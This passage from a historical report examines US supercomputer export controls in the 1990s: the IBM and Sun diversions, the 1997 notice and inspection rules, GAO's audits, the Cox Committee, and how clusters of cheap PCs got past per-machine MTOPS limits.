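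- In November an employee of the subsidiary helped install the 16 computers, and Ofort ordered one more for about $600,000. It left the Netherlands in February 1997.

Some sources therefore count 16 computers and others 17. According to Miller (1998), the subsidiary had told IBM's headquarters that the computers were for oil field research. A spokesman quoted by the Acronym Institute (1998) said that IBM had tried to recall the machines but that the reseller refused to cooperate. On July 31, 1998, the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts and received the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, about four times the value of the sales.

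The Russian government said it had bought the computers legally. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Rejects Call for Supercomputer Inquiry* (1998) reports that Russia refused American requests for an investigation. Russia also said US negotiators had promised it supercomputers if it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, but Clinton administration officials denied this. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*, the two governments settled the dispute in September 1999 by moving the 16 computers to a civilian computing center in the same city.

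In the Chinese case, a Hong Kong distributor supplied a Sun Microsystems server in early 1997 to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, which offered courses on missile and rocket technology. Sun recovered the computer that November. BIS's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003) announced fines of $291,000 for Sun and two subsidiaries and $22,000 for the distributor. The settlement also covered two servers sold to the Egyptian army and an end-user certificate that Sun had altered before giving it to investigators.

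### The act of November 1997

President Clinton signed the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 on November 18, 1997, after twice threatening to veto it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). Five sections of the act dealt with computers. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* reproduces them with later amendments.

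| Section | Main requirements in 1997 |
|---|---|
| 1211 | Notice to the government before any export above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country; a report to Congress and a waiting period before the President could raise that level or remove a country |
| 1212 | A list for Congress of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported since January 25, 1996 |
| 1213 | Post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a Tier 3 country, with annual reports on the results |
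| 1214 | A GAO study of the risks of selling Tier 3 countries computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS; a way for exporters to ask the government about questionable buyers |
| 1215 | A list of the congressional committees that would receive the reports |

The Commerce Department began the notice procedure on February 3, 1998. Commerce had 24 hours to pass each notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a license. Exporters had been deciding for themselves whether a Tier 3 customer was civilian, and the government now checked their judgment.

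Under the act, a new notification level took effect 180 days after the President reported it to Congress, while the removal of a country from Tier 3 took effect after 120 days. The President could not remove nuclear-weapon states outside NATO (Russia and China). He also could not remove countries that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and were on the list of states that must ratify the test ban treaty for it to take effect (India, Israel and Pakistan). He could still change the license level for all five countries without waiting.

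William Reinsch of the Commerce Department called the new requirements "unrealistic both philosophically and procedurally" five days before Clinton signed the act. He said they would infringe on the President's conduct of foreign policy, waste inspectors' time, burden the intelligence agencies with routine license work, and help foreign competitors.

The act was also an imperfect response to the diversions. Exporters already needed a license to sell a computer of any speed for nuclear weapons work, so the sales to Russia were already illegal. The four Silicon Graphics servers had a combined rating of about 4,400 MTOPS, or 1,100 each if they were alike. The Arms Control Association gives 10,000 MTOPS for the IBM computers. If that was the total for the first 16, they averaged 625 each. On these figures, 20 of the 21 computers sent to Russia were probably below 2,000 MTOPS, so the new law would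 not have required their sellers to notify anyone.

The notice procedure could help an exporter who had been misled about a customer, because the government could tell the exporter who the customer really was. It was less suited to a seller like IBM's subsidiary, which already knew and had gone ahead after the German government refused to approve the first sale. Prosecution dealt more directly with that kind of case.

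### What happened to 938 notices

GAO examined the 938 notices that exporters filed between February 3, 1998, and March 19, 1999. The agencies let 828 of the exports proceed without a license and objected to 101. The department returned the other nine notices as incomplete.

| Destination | Notices | Objections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 59 | 12% |
| Israel | 95 | 10 | 11% |
| Russia | 94 | 3 | 3% |
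| India | 39 | 21 | 54% |
| All others | 207 | 8 | 4% |

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 59 exports, and the Defense Department to 55. Half of the agency's objections concerned Chinese telecommunications companies, which it believed had close ties to the military. India's share was high mostly because of the sanctions the United States imposed after the May 1998 nuclear tests. Russia's share may have been low partly because exporters were more cautious. A company that knew its customer had military or weapons connections had to apply for a license directly, and companies submitted 31 such applications for Russia in about the same period.

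Of the 101 exports that drew objections, the Commerce Department later licensed 16, with conditions, and denied licenses for six. It returned the other 79 applications without a decision, which blocked those sales unless the exporter applied again. The procedure therefore stopped at most 85 of the 938 exports, or 9 percent. The true figure is uncertain because the department did not track new applications, and some customers had canceled their orders for other reasons. Some exporters withdrew their applications and sold the customers machines rated below 2,000 MTOPS.

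GAO and the Commerce Department disagreed about nine of the objections, which concerned buyers that had received American computers without a license before the act. GAO took these cases as evidence that the procedure was identifying suspect customers. The department replied that they represented only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. Four of the nine are weaker evidence for GAO's view, because the buyers were Indian and the agencies objected to those sales because of the sanctions. The other five, four in China and one in Israel, are better examples of buyers whom exporters had accepted and the government suspected.

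The 828 clearances are not good evidence that the buyers were harmless, either. According to a November 1998 Defense Department study, officials assumed a buyer was legitimate when they had no information about it.

### Inspections

A post-shipment verification is an official visit to check that an exported computer is where the exporter said it would be. The Commerce Department used diplomats stationed abroad or sent two-agent teams on trips of two or three weeks. The inspectors recorded the serial number and checked for upgrades, remote users, security that seemed too strict for a commercial site, and signs of military ownership.

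In the first year of the act, exporters sent 390 computers above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries. The department visited 104 of them, or 27 percent, including 42 of 82 in Israel, 21 of 33 in Russia and 20 of 29 in India, but only one of 191 in China. Outside China, it visited about half.

The Chinese government had long refused visits as a violation of its sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to allow some, but not to the 105 computers that had arrived after the act passed and before the agreement. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the agreement called for, because American rules did not yet require exporters to obtain one. The Commerce Department published such a rule in January 1999. The department said that trying to visit the earlier machines was futile and a poor use of its staff. GAO pointed out that the law still required the visits.

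The department reported favorable results for all 104 completed visits. Another check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers illegally to a military buyer, but the department was still investigating and counted that check as incomplete. The perfect record therefore depended partly on how the department classified its cases.

Even a completed visit revealed little about how a computer was used and could not rule out weapons work. Energy Department officials told GAO that users could easily conceal what a machine was doing. Inspectors could learn more from its internal records, but examining them was expensive and intrusive and required expert analysis. A visit could still show that a computer had disappeared, and the prospect of one might discourage a buyer from moving it.

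The Commerce Department warned that it would soon be impossible to visit every computer, because prices were falling and more machines exceeded 2,000 MTOPS each year. It also said it was taking agents away from investigations to make the visits. When GAO asked when the task would become impossible and which other checks had suffered, the department could not say. The warning was still plausible, since the law gave a bank's server the same priority as one at a research institute with military ties.

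In October 1999 Congress eased the requirement by tying it to the notification level, so that each increase in that level also reduced the number of new machines to visit. In January 2002 the official in charge of export enforcement testified that about 700 inspections were still outstanding, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Some were for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled, but he also said that Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced machines with possible military uses.

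### The Cox Committee

In 1998, the House of Representatives created a select committee, chaired by Representative Christopher Cox, to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed technology to China when they launched satellites on Chinese rockets. The committee also looked at computers. It sent a classified report to the President in January 1999 and released a public version on May 25.

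McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the 1997 act as partly a response to this committee, but Congress passed the act before the committee existed. The committee's report later criticized how the act was working in China.

The committee concluded that Chinese buyers had circumvented the controls and that American officials had not enforced them properly. It found that buyers were linking less powerful computers to gain speed, and that exporters could not reliably identify military customers because private and state-owned Chinese companies were too hard to tell apart. It also worried that Chinese students using computers at American laboratories and universities might be working for Chinese intelligence.

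Its most striking evidence was the growth in sales. Unlicensed sales to China rose from 23 machines in 1996 to 123 in 1997. It also said that China might have received 603 high-performance computers since 1996, but that total was probably too high. It included 434 computers for the first nine months of 1998, which were exports that companies had told the government they planned to make. GAO counted 191 computers exported to China in the year to November 17, 1998, which includes those nine months. At least 243 of the planned sales had therefore not appeared in the export records by then, so the total was probably no more than about 360.

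The committee judged that China was using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but acknowledged that information about specific military uses was limited. It thought machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS could help with two-dimensional simulations of warheads, and that complete three-dimensional simulations required at least a million MTOPS. That is more than five times the highest threshold the United States ever set in MTOPS.

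Its case was stronger on inspections. The committee said that under the June 1998 agreement, American requests for a visit were not binding, a Chinese ministry would carry out the inspection, and no visit could take place more than six months after a computer arrived. It was also hard to check a buyer through official channels. In the Changsha case, China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military ties, and later said that no such institute existed.

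The White House (1999) published the committee's recommendations along with its own statement. The committee supported selling computers to China for commercial purposes, and made four recommendations about them:

- The Energy Department should review the risks of the exports, including by testing how well clusters and other combinations of computers could do national security work.
- The intelligence agencies should assess the threat every year.
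- China should accept inspections without notice by American officials by September 30, 1999. If it refused, the United States should lower the permitted performance level, deny licenses or take other measures.
- The administration should press other countries that made such computers to adopt similar policies.

The White House disagreed with some of the analysis but called most of the committee's recommendations constructive and said it was carrying them out. On computers, it agreed that sales should be for commercial use and that American officials should be able to visit the machines. But it objected that no country would accept inspections without notice, and that visiting every site, even those with harmless owners, would be wasteful.

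The committee had proposed lowering the thresholds, but on July 1, 1999, before the deadline it had suggested for China, the administration announced higher limits for all of Tier 3. In October, Congress directed the President to seek a more open inspection agreement with China but did not order him to lower any limit.

### The arguments in the hearings

At the Senate hearing on GAO's audit in September 1998, Thad Cochran said Congress had wanted the government to have a greater role in determining who would use the computers and how. This was the best argument for the notice procedure, because exporters wanted to make the sale and lacked intelligence about their customers, as the Silicon Graphics case suggested. The procedure delayed most legitimate sales by no more than ten days. After GAO's audit of the 938 notices, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee made a similar point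 at a House hearing. He said people could debate whether the agencies had objected to too many exports or too few, but the government needed to see where the machines were going.

Supporters of making the President report to Congress argued that officials had been loosening controls without saying what they were trying to protect. In February 2000 GAO told senators that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable," the terms used to justify the 1999 increase. The President's first report under the act, in July 1999, had left out the legally required assessment of how military uses of the computers would affect American security.

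The administration answered that technical progress had overtaken the controls (*Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, 1998). The Commerce Department also dismissed foreign availability as an outdated Cold War test. GAO responded by citing the department's own annual report of March 1998, which said that effective controls depended on setting levels above foreign availability.

In May 2000, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs considered two proposals supported by computer exporters at its hearing *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000). One would have lifted license requirements for nearly all destinations once an item was available abroad or sold on a mass market. The other would have shortened the 180-day wait. Senator Joseph Lieberman noted that children's PlayStations now had performance once reserved for supercomputers, but said that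 the same power had dangerous military uses. Fred Thompson, the chairman, warned that overly tight controls could badly hurt a crucial industry and that loose ones could help an adversary defeat American forces.

Thompson asked who would decide whether a product was available abroad or sold on a mass market, and whether anyone could do so objectively. If the answer was a matter of judgment, he did not want the Commerce Department to decide alone. He also asked how short the congressional review could become before it effectively ended oversight. Harold Johnson of GAO accepted that computer technology had advanced exponentially, and said a proper analysis might show that the real security concerns began above the current limits. GAO was therefore asking for the limits to be justified, and did not assume they should be lower.

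The exporters had a good argument against the wait. From August 1999 the civilian limit for Tier 3 was doubling about every six and a half months, so a notification level could be nearly a full doubling out of date by the time it took effect. The wait did not directly prevent sales, but it required companies to give ten days' notice for some machines that no longer needed a license, and it gave inspectors more machines to visit.

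### A shorter wait and a failed repeal

On October 30, 2000, Congress cut the wait for a new notification level from 180 days to 60, not counting days after Congress had adjourned for the year. It left the wait for removing a country from Tier 3 at 120 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Congress reduced the period from 120 days to 60, which confuses the two waiting periods.

The shorter wait applied only to levels that the President reported from that date onward. Clinton had reported the 28,000 MTOPS level on August 30, so the full 180-day wait still applied to it, according to the Federal Register (2000). The 85,000 MTOPS level, which he announced in January 2001, was subject to the shorter wait and soon replaced the 28,000 MTOPS level.

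That January, Clinton said he supported ending the controls on computer hardware but was keeping them because the 1997 act required it. He recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal those provisions. In May 2003 the House rejected an amendment to do so, 217 to 207.

By then the notification and license levels were the same, so repeal would mainly have ended the mandatory inspections, the reports to Congress and the 60-day wait. It would also have removed an obstacle to reform, because officials could not entirely abandon CTP while the act used it to define which computers it covered.

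## How did clusters of ordinary machines defeat a limit set per machine?

The MTOPS limits applied to each computer separately, so a buyer who could not get one fast machine could buy several slower ones and connect them. Exporters did not add up the ratings of computers on a local network. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 1998 control list required exporters to combine ratings only if the processors shared memory or specially designed hardware connected the processors.

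A cluster on Ethernet, the standard office network, therefore had the same rating as its fastest machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept this rule when it replaced CTP in 2006. In the examples in its guide, a cluster of four-processor servers has the same rating whether it contains two servers or 256. A Cray machine with 1,024 processors of the same speed, as many as in the 256 servers, has a rating 256 times the cluster's because Cray's own network connects them.

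### Dividing a problem

To run a weather model on a cluster, a programmer gives each computer one region of the map. The computers calculate the next few minutes of weather for their regions, then exchange the values along their borders, since the wind in one region soon affects the next. They must finish this exchange before they can start another step. Adding computers makes each region smaller and the arithmetic quicker, but the exchange still takes time.

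Suppose one computer needs 10 seconds to do the arithmetic for each step, and the exchange over an office network takes 1 second however many computers there are. Ten computers need 2 seconds per step, 1 for the arithmetic and 1 for the exchange, so they are five times as fast as one. A hundred computers need 1.1 seconds and are about nine times as fast. Adding more computers can never make the group more than ten times as fast as one, because the exchange still takes 1 second. If the exchange takes only 0.1 seconds, ten computers are about nine times as fast as one, and a hundred are 50 times as fast.

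Goodman and colleagues reported in 1995 that cluster networks were usually 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside integrated parallel machines, in both data capacity and delay. Clusters therefore did best on work that needed little communication between machines, such as running many unrelated jobs or repeating one calculation on different sets of data. Such work included image analysis and some fluid-flow problems. Clusters could not compete with vector machines on weather prediction, shallow-water models, or certain large systems of equations that are hard to split up.

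A better network could change the result. Goodman and colleagues cite a simulated comparison in which 256 workstations traced air pollution over Los Angeles faster than a 16-processor Cray or a 256-processor Intel machine. The workstations were faster only when the researchers assumed a fast network, a file system designed for parallel work and very efficient messaging software.

### How many PCs match one supercomputer?

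Communication is only one source of lost speed. *Survey and Analysis of the National Security High Performance Computing Architectural Requirements* (Games, 2001) distinguishes two measures. Processor utilization is the share of its theoretical peak that a processor achieves on a real program. Parallel efficiency is the share of the ideal speedup that a program achieves when it runs on many processors. Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole system's peak that the program achieves.

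Games found that programs running at about 50 percent of peak speed on vector supercomputers often ran at 10 percent or less on machines built from ordinary microprocessors, which spent much of their time waiting for memory. One global weather model ran at 40–45 percent of peak on a six-processor Cray but only 10–15 percent on a 60-processor Silicon Graphics machine. That machine was an integrated computer, so a cluster on an office network would probably have done worse.

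These two measures are enough for a rough comparison. Suppose a vector supercomputer rated at 56,000 MTOPS, twice the Tier 3 limit of late 2000, runs a program at 40 percent of its peak. It completes 22,400 million operations per second. A PC rated at 3,500 MTOPS, about as fast as mass-market chips were that summer, runs the same program at 20 percent of its peak and completes 700 million. The buyer needs 32 times the speed of one PC:

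| Parallel efficiency of the cluster | PCs needed | Sum of their ratings (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 112,000 |
| 50% | 64 | 224,000 |
| 25% | 128 | 448,000 |
| 10% | 320 | 1,120,000 |

Each PC is at one-eighth of the limit, so none needs an individual license on grounds of speed. At $2,000 each, the 64 PCs in the second row would cost $128,000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that connecting computers added 10 to 30 percent to their cost.

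The table treats parallel efficiency as fixed, but it usually falls as a buyer adds machines. For a program like the weather model above, a cluster with a 1-second exchange can never reach ten times the speed of one PC, so no number of PCs will match the supercomputer. With a 0.1-second exchange, 48 PCs are enough. With the slower network, a hundred PCs would take about three and a half times as long as the supercomputer, which might be tolerable for work without a strict deadline.

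### From spare workstations to 70,000 MTOPS

Many early clusters used workstations that an organization already owned and left idle at night and on weekends. Free software such as Parallel Virtual Machine divided the work among them. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, built a dedicated cluster from 16 ordinary PC processors connected by Ethernet. They called it Beowulf, and the name came to mean any cluster of cheap PCs running free software, usually the Linux operating system.

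Research institutions soon adopted the idea. In *Linux Clusters at NIST*, Salamon describes how the standards institute tested PC clusters for some of the work it ran on parallel machines from IBM, Silicon Graphics and Convex. Low initial cost was one attraction, though Salamon thought it unclear how the clusters' long-term costs compared with those of manufacturer-supported machines.

According to GAO, a classified government study predicted in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously weaken the export controls by the turn of the century. Goodman and colleagues wrote a year later that a collection of computers is only as controllable as its most controllable part. Most clusters consisted of common workstations, standard networks and free software, so they had no part that officials could easily control.

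Goodman and colleagues left clusters out of their lower bound because an integrated machine can do nearly everything that a cluster of equal power can, plus some things the cluster cannot. Raising the limit to match the best clusters would have released from control integrated machines that were useful for many more problems than the clusters were.

That argument was easier to accept while clusters were small. In May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisory committee reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the limit at the time for civilian buyers in Tier 3. Livermore confirmed the figure in February 2000. By the time GAO published it that December, the limit had risen to 28,000 MTOPS, still 40 percent of what a cluster could reach. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective because they could not stop countries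 of concern from linking uncontrolled ones.

Livermore's analysis called it inconsistent to license individual computers when clusters exceeded both the existing and proposed limits. It warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security." Officials who believed that refusing a license had denied a country the computing power might see no need to prepare for what the country could do with it.

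The 70,000 MTOPS figure is inexact. The export rules gave clusters no combined rating, and GAO cautions against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of processors, because processors also spend time distributing tasks and exchanging results. GAO does not explain where the figure came from. Livermore estimated that commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best integrated parallel machines. If this means a third as well for the same total rating, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster did at most about as much useful work as a 23,000 MTOPS integrated machine, which a Tier 3 buyer could already get without an individual license.

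Known clusters had reached 70,000 MTOPS, but a buyer could go further. The ratings of 20 PCs at 3,500 MTOPS each add up to 70,000 MTOPS, and a university or weapons laboratory could easily house more than 20.

GAO also found that a computer facility in India was advertising a new design that used clusters of workstations and commercially available connections. The facility was on the Commerce Department's list of foreign buyers that posed an unacceptable risk of diverting goods to weapons of mass destruction or missiles. American companies needed a license to sell to it, so it faced stricter rules than most Tier 3 buyers. However, the advertisement does not prove how well the system performed, and GAO does not give the system's speed or say what the facility used it for.

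### Running a cluster

Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people all over the world, including in China and India, knew how to build clusters. Laboratory staff were in contact with some of these people, who were solving the same types of technical computing problems as the laboratory. But the officials stressed that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Its operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data among the computers, their disks, the network and long-term storage. Manufacturers of integrated machines supplied software for this, and without it people had to do the work by hand.

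Livermore's analysis suggests that the need for technical support was a weaker obstacle in the countries that most worried officials. American laboratories usually paid manufacturers for this support, but India and China had plenty of skilled workers who could provide it at low wages. The system software that made the computers work together was also widely available, and programming a cluster was much like programming most other commercial parallel machines.

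In *Fact Sheet on Export Controls on High Performance Computers*, a message to a mailing list for cluster builders, Lindahl (2001) noted that the government had not extended its software controls when it raised the limit that January. By his reading, a ready-made package of Beowulf software remained uncontrolled even though Iraq could use it to build a machine above the limit.

Programs written for older supercomputers were a more serious obstacle. Weather and ocean researchers told Games that converting their programs to run on processors with separate memories was very difficult and took three years and substantial resources. One attempt to convert a wave-forecasting program failed, apparently because the researchers could not divide the work evenly among the processors. A country without old programs to convert would avoid some of this effort, but it would have to write its own programs.

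Games interviewed military and intelligence users in ten fields, including weather forecasting, armor design, stealth and missile defense. Machines built from ordinary microprocessors were useful in all of them except codebreaking, and that exception probably concerned methods other than trying every key. This was a two-week survey by one person, and it did not cover the Energy Department's nuclear work. The microprocessor machines included large integrated systems as well as clusters, so the survey shows that expensive vector processors were often unnecessary, but not that a cluster of PCs would have been enough.

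Some members of the Commerce Department's advisory committee and a Defense Department official still saw a role for limits on individual machines. They told GAO that clusters might be impractical for problems that programmers could not divide and for battlefield work that needed rapid answers. Denying a country a fast single machine could prevent it from doing such work. In his August 2000 report, the President acknowledged that a small number of these applications remained, but did not name them.

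### Machines that grew after delivery

Buyers could also exceed the limit by adding processors to a single computer, because empty processor slots did not count toward its rating. In late 2000, for example, a company could have sold a Tier 3 customer an eight-slot computer containing four of the new 6,100 MTOPS chips. The computer would have been rated at about 24,000 MTOPS and would not have needed an individual license. The buyer could then have filled the other four slots, raising the rating to about 48,000 MTOPS.

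Adding processors to a shared-memory machine avoided the main weakness of a cluster. The processors all ran under one operating system, so most programs could use the new ones without changes. Owners of Cray's CS6400 could even insert processors while a program was running, although the number of slots limited how far they could upgrade. Larger parallel machines with separate memories could grow a hundredfold or more, but big installations usually required the manufacturer's help, which gave the company a chance to notice the expansion.

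GAO wrote in 1998 that a buyer could "in theory" secretly upgrade an exported computer beyond the limit. It asked the agencies about violations, but they provided no evidence that any country of concern had upgraded an American machine in breach of the rules.

This is only weak evidence that nobody did. Embassy staff had inspected 20 exported computers in the previous three calendar years, and Commerce Department teams had made 19 more visits in 1997. These checks covered a tiny fraction of the thousands of machines exported, and China had allowed no visits. Buyers also had less reason to take the risk once they could connect uncontrolled machines instead.

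### A limit on each item

A weapons laboratory can get the computing it needs from any set of machines that work together well enough, so a limit on each machine affects how many the laboratory has to buy more than how much computing it can have. If officials had lowered the limit from 28,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, a buyer using machines just below the limit would have needed at least four times as many. On a problem that requires constant communication between machines, the extra machines might not have worked together well enough. On a problem that divides easily, they would have worked but needed more space and electricity.

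In the 1980s, a limit on each machine also roughly limited the total computing power a buyer could assemble. Cheap microprocessors, standard networks and free software later let buyers get past that limit by linking ordinary machines, without any change in the rules.

Adding up the ratings of networked computers would have caused other problems. A bank with 100 PCs of 1,000 MTOPS each on its office network would have counted as owning a 100,000 MTOPS computer. The seller could not have known from the order whether the customer wanted the PCs for correspondence or simulations, and the customer could have switched later with free software. To enforce a limit on the total, officials would have needed to know what each customer had bought from every dealer. A rule that counts the total computing used to train an AI model raises a similar problem if developers spread the training over several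 sites.

The controls on fast links between computers did not close the gap, because both the Wassenaar list and *Category 4* exempted the network controllers that connect a computer to an ordinary network. GAO collected 12 ideas for improving the controls as a whole, but most did not address clusters.

Restrictions based on the buyer's purpose avoided this weakness. The 16 linked computers that IBM's subsidiary sold to Arzamas-16 were each probably far below the MTOPS limit, but the sale was still illegal because the subsidiary knew the buyer was a nuclear weapons laboratory.

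## Did the controls slow anyone down, and what did they cost?

Refusing to sell a laboratory a fast computer delays its weapons only if the laboratory has no other good way to do the work. The refusal may also persuade its government to build its own computers. Judging the controls therefore requires knowing whether they kept machines from the countries they targeted, whether this held back military programs, and whether it pushed those countries into making supercomputers. There is fairly good evidence about who obtained which machines, but very poor evidence about military delay.

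### Denial during the Cold War

Goodman and colleagues wrote in 1995 that the controls on high-performance computers had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations," citing the small number of known covert acquisitions. That count would miss any buyer who hid a computer well. But the early machines were hard to hide, and Johnston thinks the system worked until the mid to late 1980s.

Customers also had few other suppliers. According to Johnston, CoCom concluded in May 1991, a month before the United States and Japan settled on 195 MTOPS, that the best computers available outside its member countries were rated at 26 MTOPS. This figure must have referred to computers on the open market, because the Soviet Union and China had already built faster ones for themselves.

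The United States never completely cut off computer sales to the Soviet Union. The Ford administration let Control Data, an American manufacturer, sell several of its Cyber computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, and officials approved other systems for Soviet air traffic control and a truck plant on the Kama River. The Carter and Reagan administrations later canceled several high-end sales in response to events such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet access therefore depended on diplomacy as well as on a computer's speed.

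These countries could not afford some of the computers they lacked. Goodman and colleagues wrote in a 1994 paper with three Russian computer scientists that the main barriers to workstations in Russia had little to do with export controls. Few Russian organizations could pay tens of thousands of dollars for a workstation, and repairs were hard to arrange.

### Available from whom?

In 1998, GAO found that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. It based this finding partly on manufacturers' reports. Of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide, two reported no sales to Tier 3 countries. The third, Fujitsu, reported some of its sales only by region, so GAO could not tell whether any went to Tier 3. A British company said it could make such machines but had never sold one outside the European Union. The Commerce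 Department objected that a number of foreign manufacturers competed with American ones, but GAO's staff had visited Singapore and learned from government and commercial sources that the country could not yet produce high-performance computers.

This seems to conflict with the 1995 Stanford study, in which Goodman and colleagues judged that the export of machines of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. If no foreign company would freely sell a 3,000 MTOPS machine, it is unclear why the United States could not deny one to China.

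As Reinsch told the Senate, a buyer could get American machines through a third country. Suppose a German company buys a workstation from Silicon Graphics without a license. Two years later it sells the workstation to a dealer, the dealer sells it to a buyer in a Tier 3 country, and the buyer adds processors. The sale does not count as foreign availability because no foreign manufacturer took part, but the United States has still lost control of the computer. German officials told GAO that exporters were responsible for knowing the American re-export rules.

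GAO and the Stanford team could therefore both be right, but neither knew how many American machines had reached forbidden buyers by such routes, which would have been the most useful figure. GAO could not establish whether improper re-exports from Tier 1 countries had occurred. The diversions to Russian and Chinese laboratories proved that leakage was possible, but not that it was common.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also told GAO that foreign availability was difficult to determine, and that the United States helped create it by exporting computers and computer parts. On this view, officials who cited foreign availability as a reason to raise a limit were partly citing the results of earlier US exports.

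By then, American companies could sell directly to civilian buyers in Tier 3, so foreign suppliers hardly mattered to those buyers. Between January 1996 and September 1997, China received 77 American computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more, Israel 48, Russia 28 and India 19. The 77 machines in China had a combined rating of about 239,000 MTOPS. By GAO's figures, a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip was rated at 408 MTOPS, so fewer than 600 such PCs would have matched that total. The PCs would have been much less useful for problems that are hard to divide among machines, but the comparison shows how little of the world's computing power the export rules still covered.

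### Machines built in China, India and Russia

All three countries had supercomputer programs before the 1996 rule. The table's figures up to 1992 come from Goodman and colleagues, and the later ones come from GAO. The two sets are in different units, so they can be compared only roughly.

| Machine | Country | Date | Peak performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy-I (Yinhe in Chinese) | China | 1983 | 100 million instructions per second |
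| Elbrus-2 | Soviet Union | Mid-1980s | 94 Mflops |
| Galaxy-II | China | 1992 | 400 Mflops |
| Param 8600 | India | 1992 | 1,500 Mflops |
| Param series | India | By 1998 | About 2,000 MTOPS (estimate) |
| Galaxy and Dawning series | China | By 1998 | About 2,500 MTOPS (estimate) |
| Latest Galaxy | China | By 1998 | 13,000 MTOPS (announced by China) |

American officials had not confirmed the Chinese announcement, and India had refused to let them test a Param. An Energy Department official told GAO that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. Various observers put Russia three to ten years behind the West.

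The gap with the United States was large throughout. In 1978 a defense university in Changsha set out to build a machine like the 160-Mflops Cray-1, and its Galaxy-I passed state tests five years later. Galaxy-II followed in 1992 with four processors averaging 100 Mflops each, so each was slower than the Cray-1's single processor. India's Param 8600 reached its peak by combining 64 processors that averaged about 23 Mflops. One processor of the Cray C90, an American supercomputer of the early 1990s, was rated at 1,437 MTOPS, and a C90 could contain 16. By 1998 American and Japanese companies were competing for sales at around 20,000 MTOPS and above, eight to ten times the estimates for the Chinese and Indian machines. If the announced speed of the latest Galaxy was accurate, China had closed much of that gap.

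India offers the best evidence that controls prompted a country to build its own supercomputers. In 1986 its weather bureau installed an American Cray X-MP under security conditions that kept the country's scientists from using it. According to Goodman and colleagues, Indians turned to domestic designs because they disliked these conditions and the high price of foreign supercomputers. The United States had approved this sale, so the license terms may have encouraged a rival as much as a refusal would have. But controls and price may not fully explain India's effort, since its engineers had probably built their first multiprocessor, a small machine with four Intel processors, in the same year that the Cray arrived.

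The Indian program also created a small new supplier. By the mid-1990s customers had installed more than 30 Param systems, including some in Canada, Germany, France, Britain and Russia.

The effect on China is harder to judge. Its government concentrated on products that Chinese companies could export and on importing technology they could not make well. Supercomputers fit neither plan because Chinese companies could not build competitive ones and foreign governments restricted their sale. Goodman and colleagues describe the government's support as piecemeal, mostly for basic research, and spread over a dozen or more institutes. The restrictions seem to have left Chinese designers with a protected home market but no large national program to supply it.

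Soviet designers had worked on multiprocessors since the early 1960s. According to the 1994 paper, both Soviet and Western security policies forced the Soviet industry to develop largely independently, and its engineers were forbidden to use Western components. The paper attributes the Soviet lag chiefly to a cumbersome political and economic system and to weak chip-making. Soviet factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western factories were putting over a million on a chip. Western controls also covered some chip-making technology and may have contributed to this weakness, but the paper does not specify how much.

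Events after the Cold War suggest that isolation had both hindered and protected the Soviet computer industry. Russia's most powerful wholly domestic machine, the Macro-Pipeline Processor, went into production in the early 1990s. Its makers stopped after four because they had no more paying customers. The economic collapse was a major cause, but Russian buyers who still had money preferred imported workstations and PCs.

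Goodman and colleagues expected the same pressure elsewhere. Low engineering wages had once made it cheaper for a country to develop a parallel computer than to import one, but falling American prices were removing that advantage. Supporters of exports could therefore argue on security grounds that selling ordinary machines might discourage other countries from learning to build better ones. The argument poorly predicted what happened in China, which later built some of the world's fastest computers.

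Until the late 1990s, however, all three countries relied increasingly on Western chips. Their engineers favored Intel's i860 and the transputer, a British microprocessor designed to be linked to other transputers. Manufacturers had made more than a million transputers by 1994, and the main distributor had an office in India. Controls on complete computers had therefore shifted some demand to parts that were much harder to track. The countries still had to design circuit boards and write software. India's main center for this work employed over a hundred software developers, and moving programs to the new machines remained one of its main concerns.

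### Delay to weapons programs

Neither GAO's 1998 audits nor the 1995 Stanford study estimates how much time the controls added to any weapons program. Making such an estimate would require knowing when a program would have used a better computer, what its staff used instead, and whether a lack of computing power was delaying the work. American officials did not have this information. GAO had found that, outside nuclear weapons, they did not even know how particular countries would use the machines. The Energy Department's nuclear study considered what countries might gain from new computers, not how long they had already been delayed.

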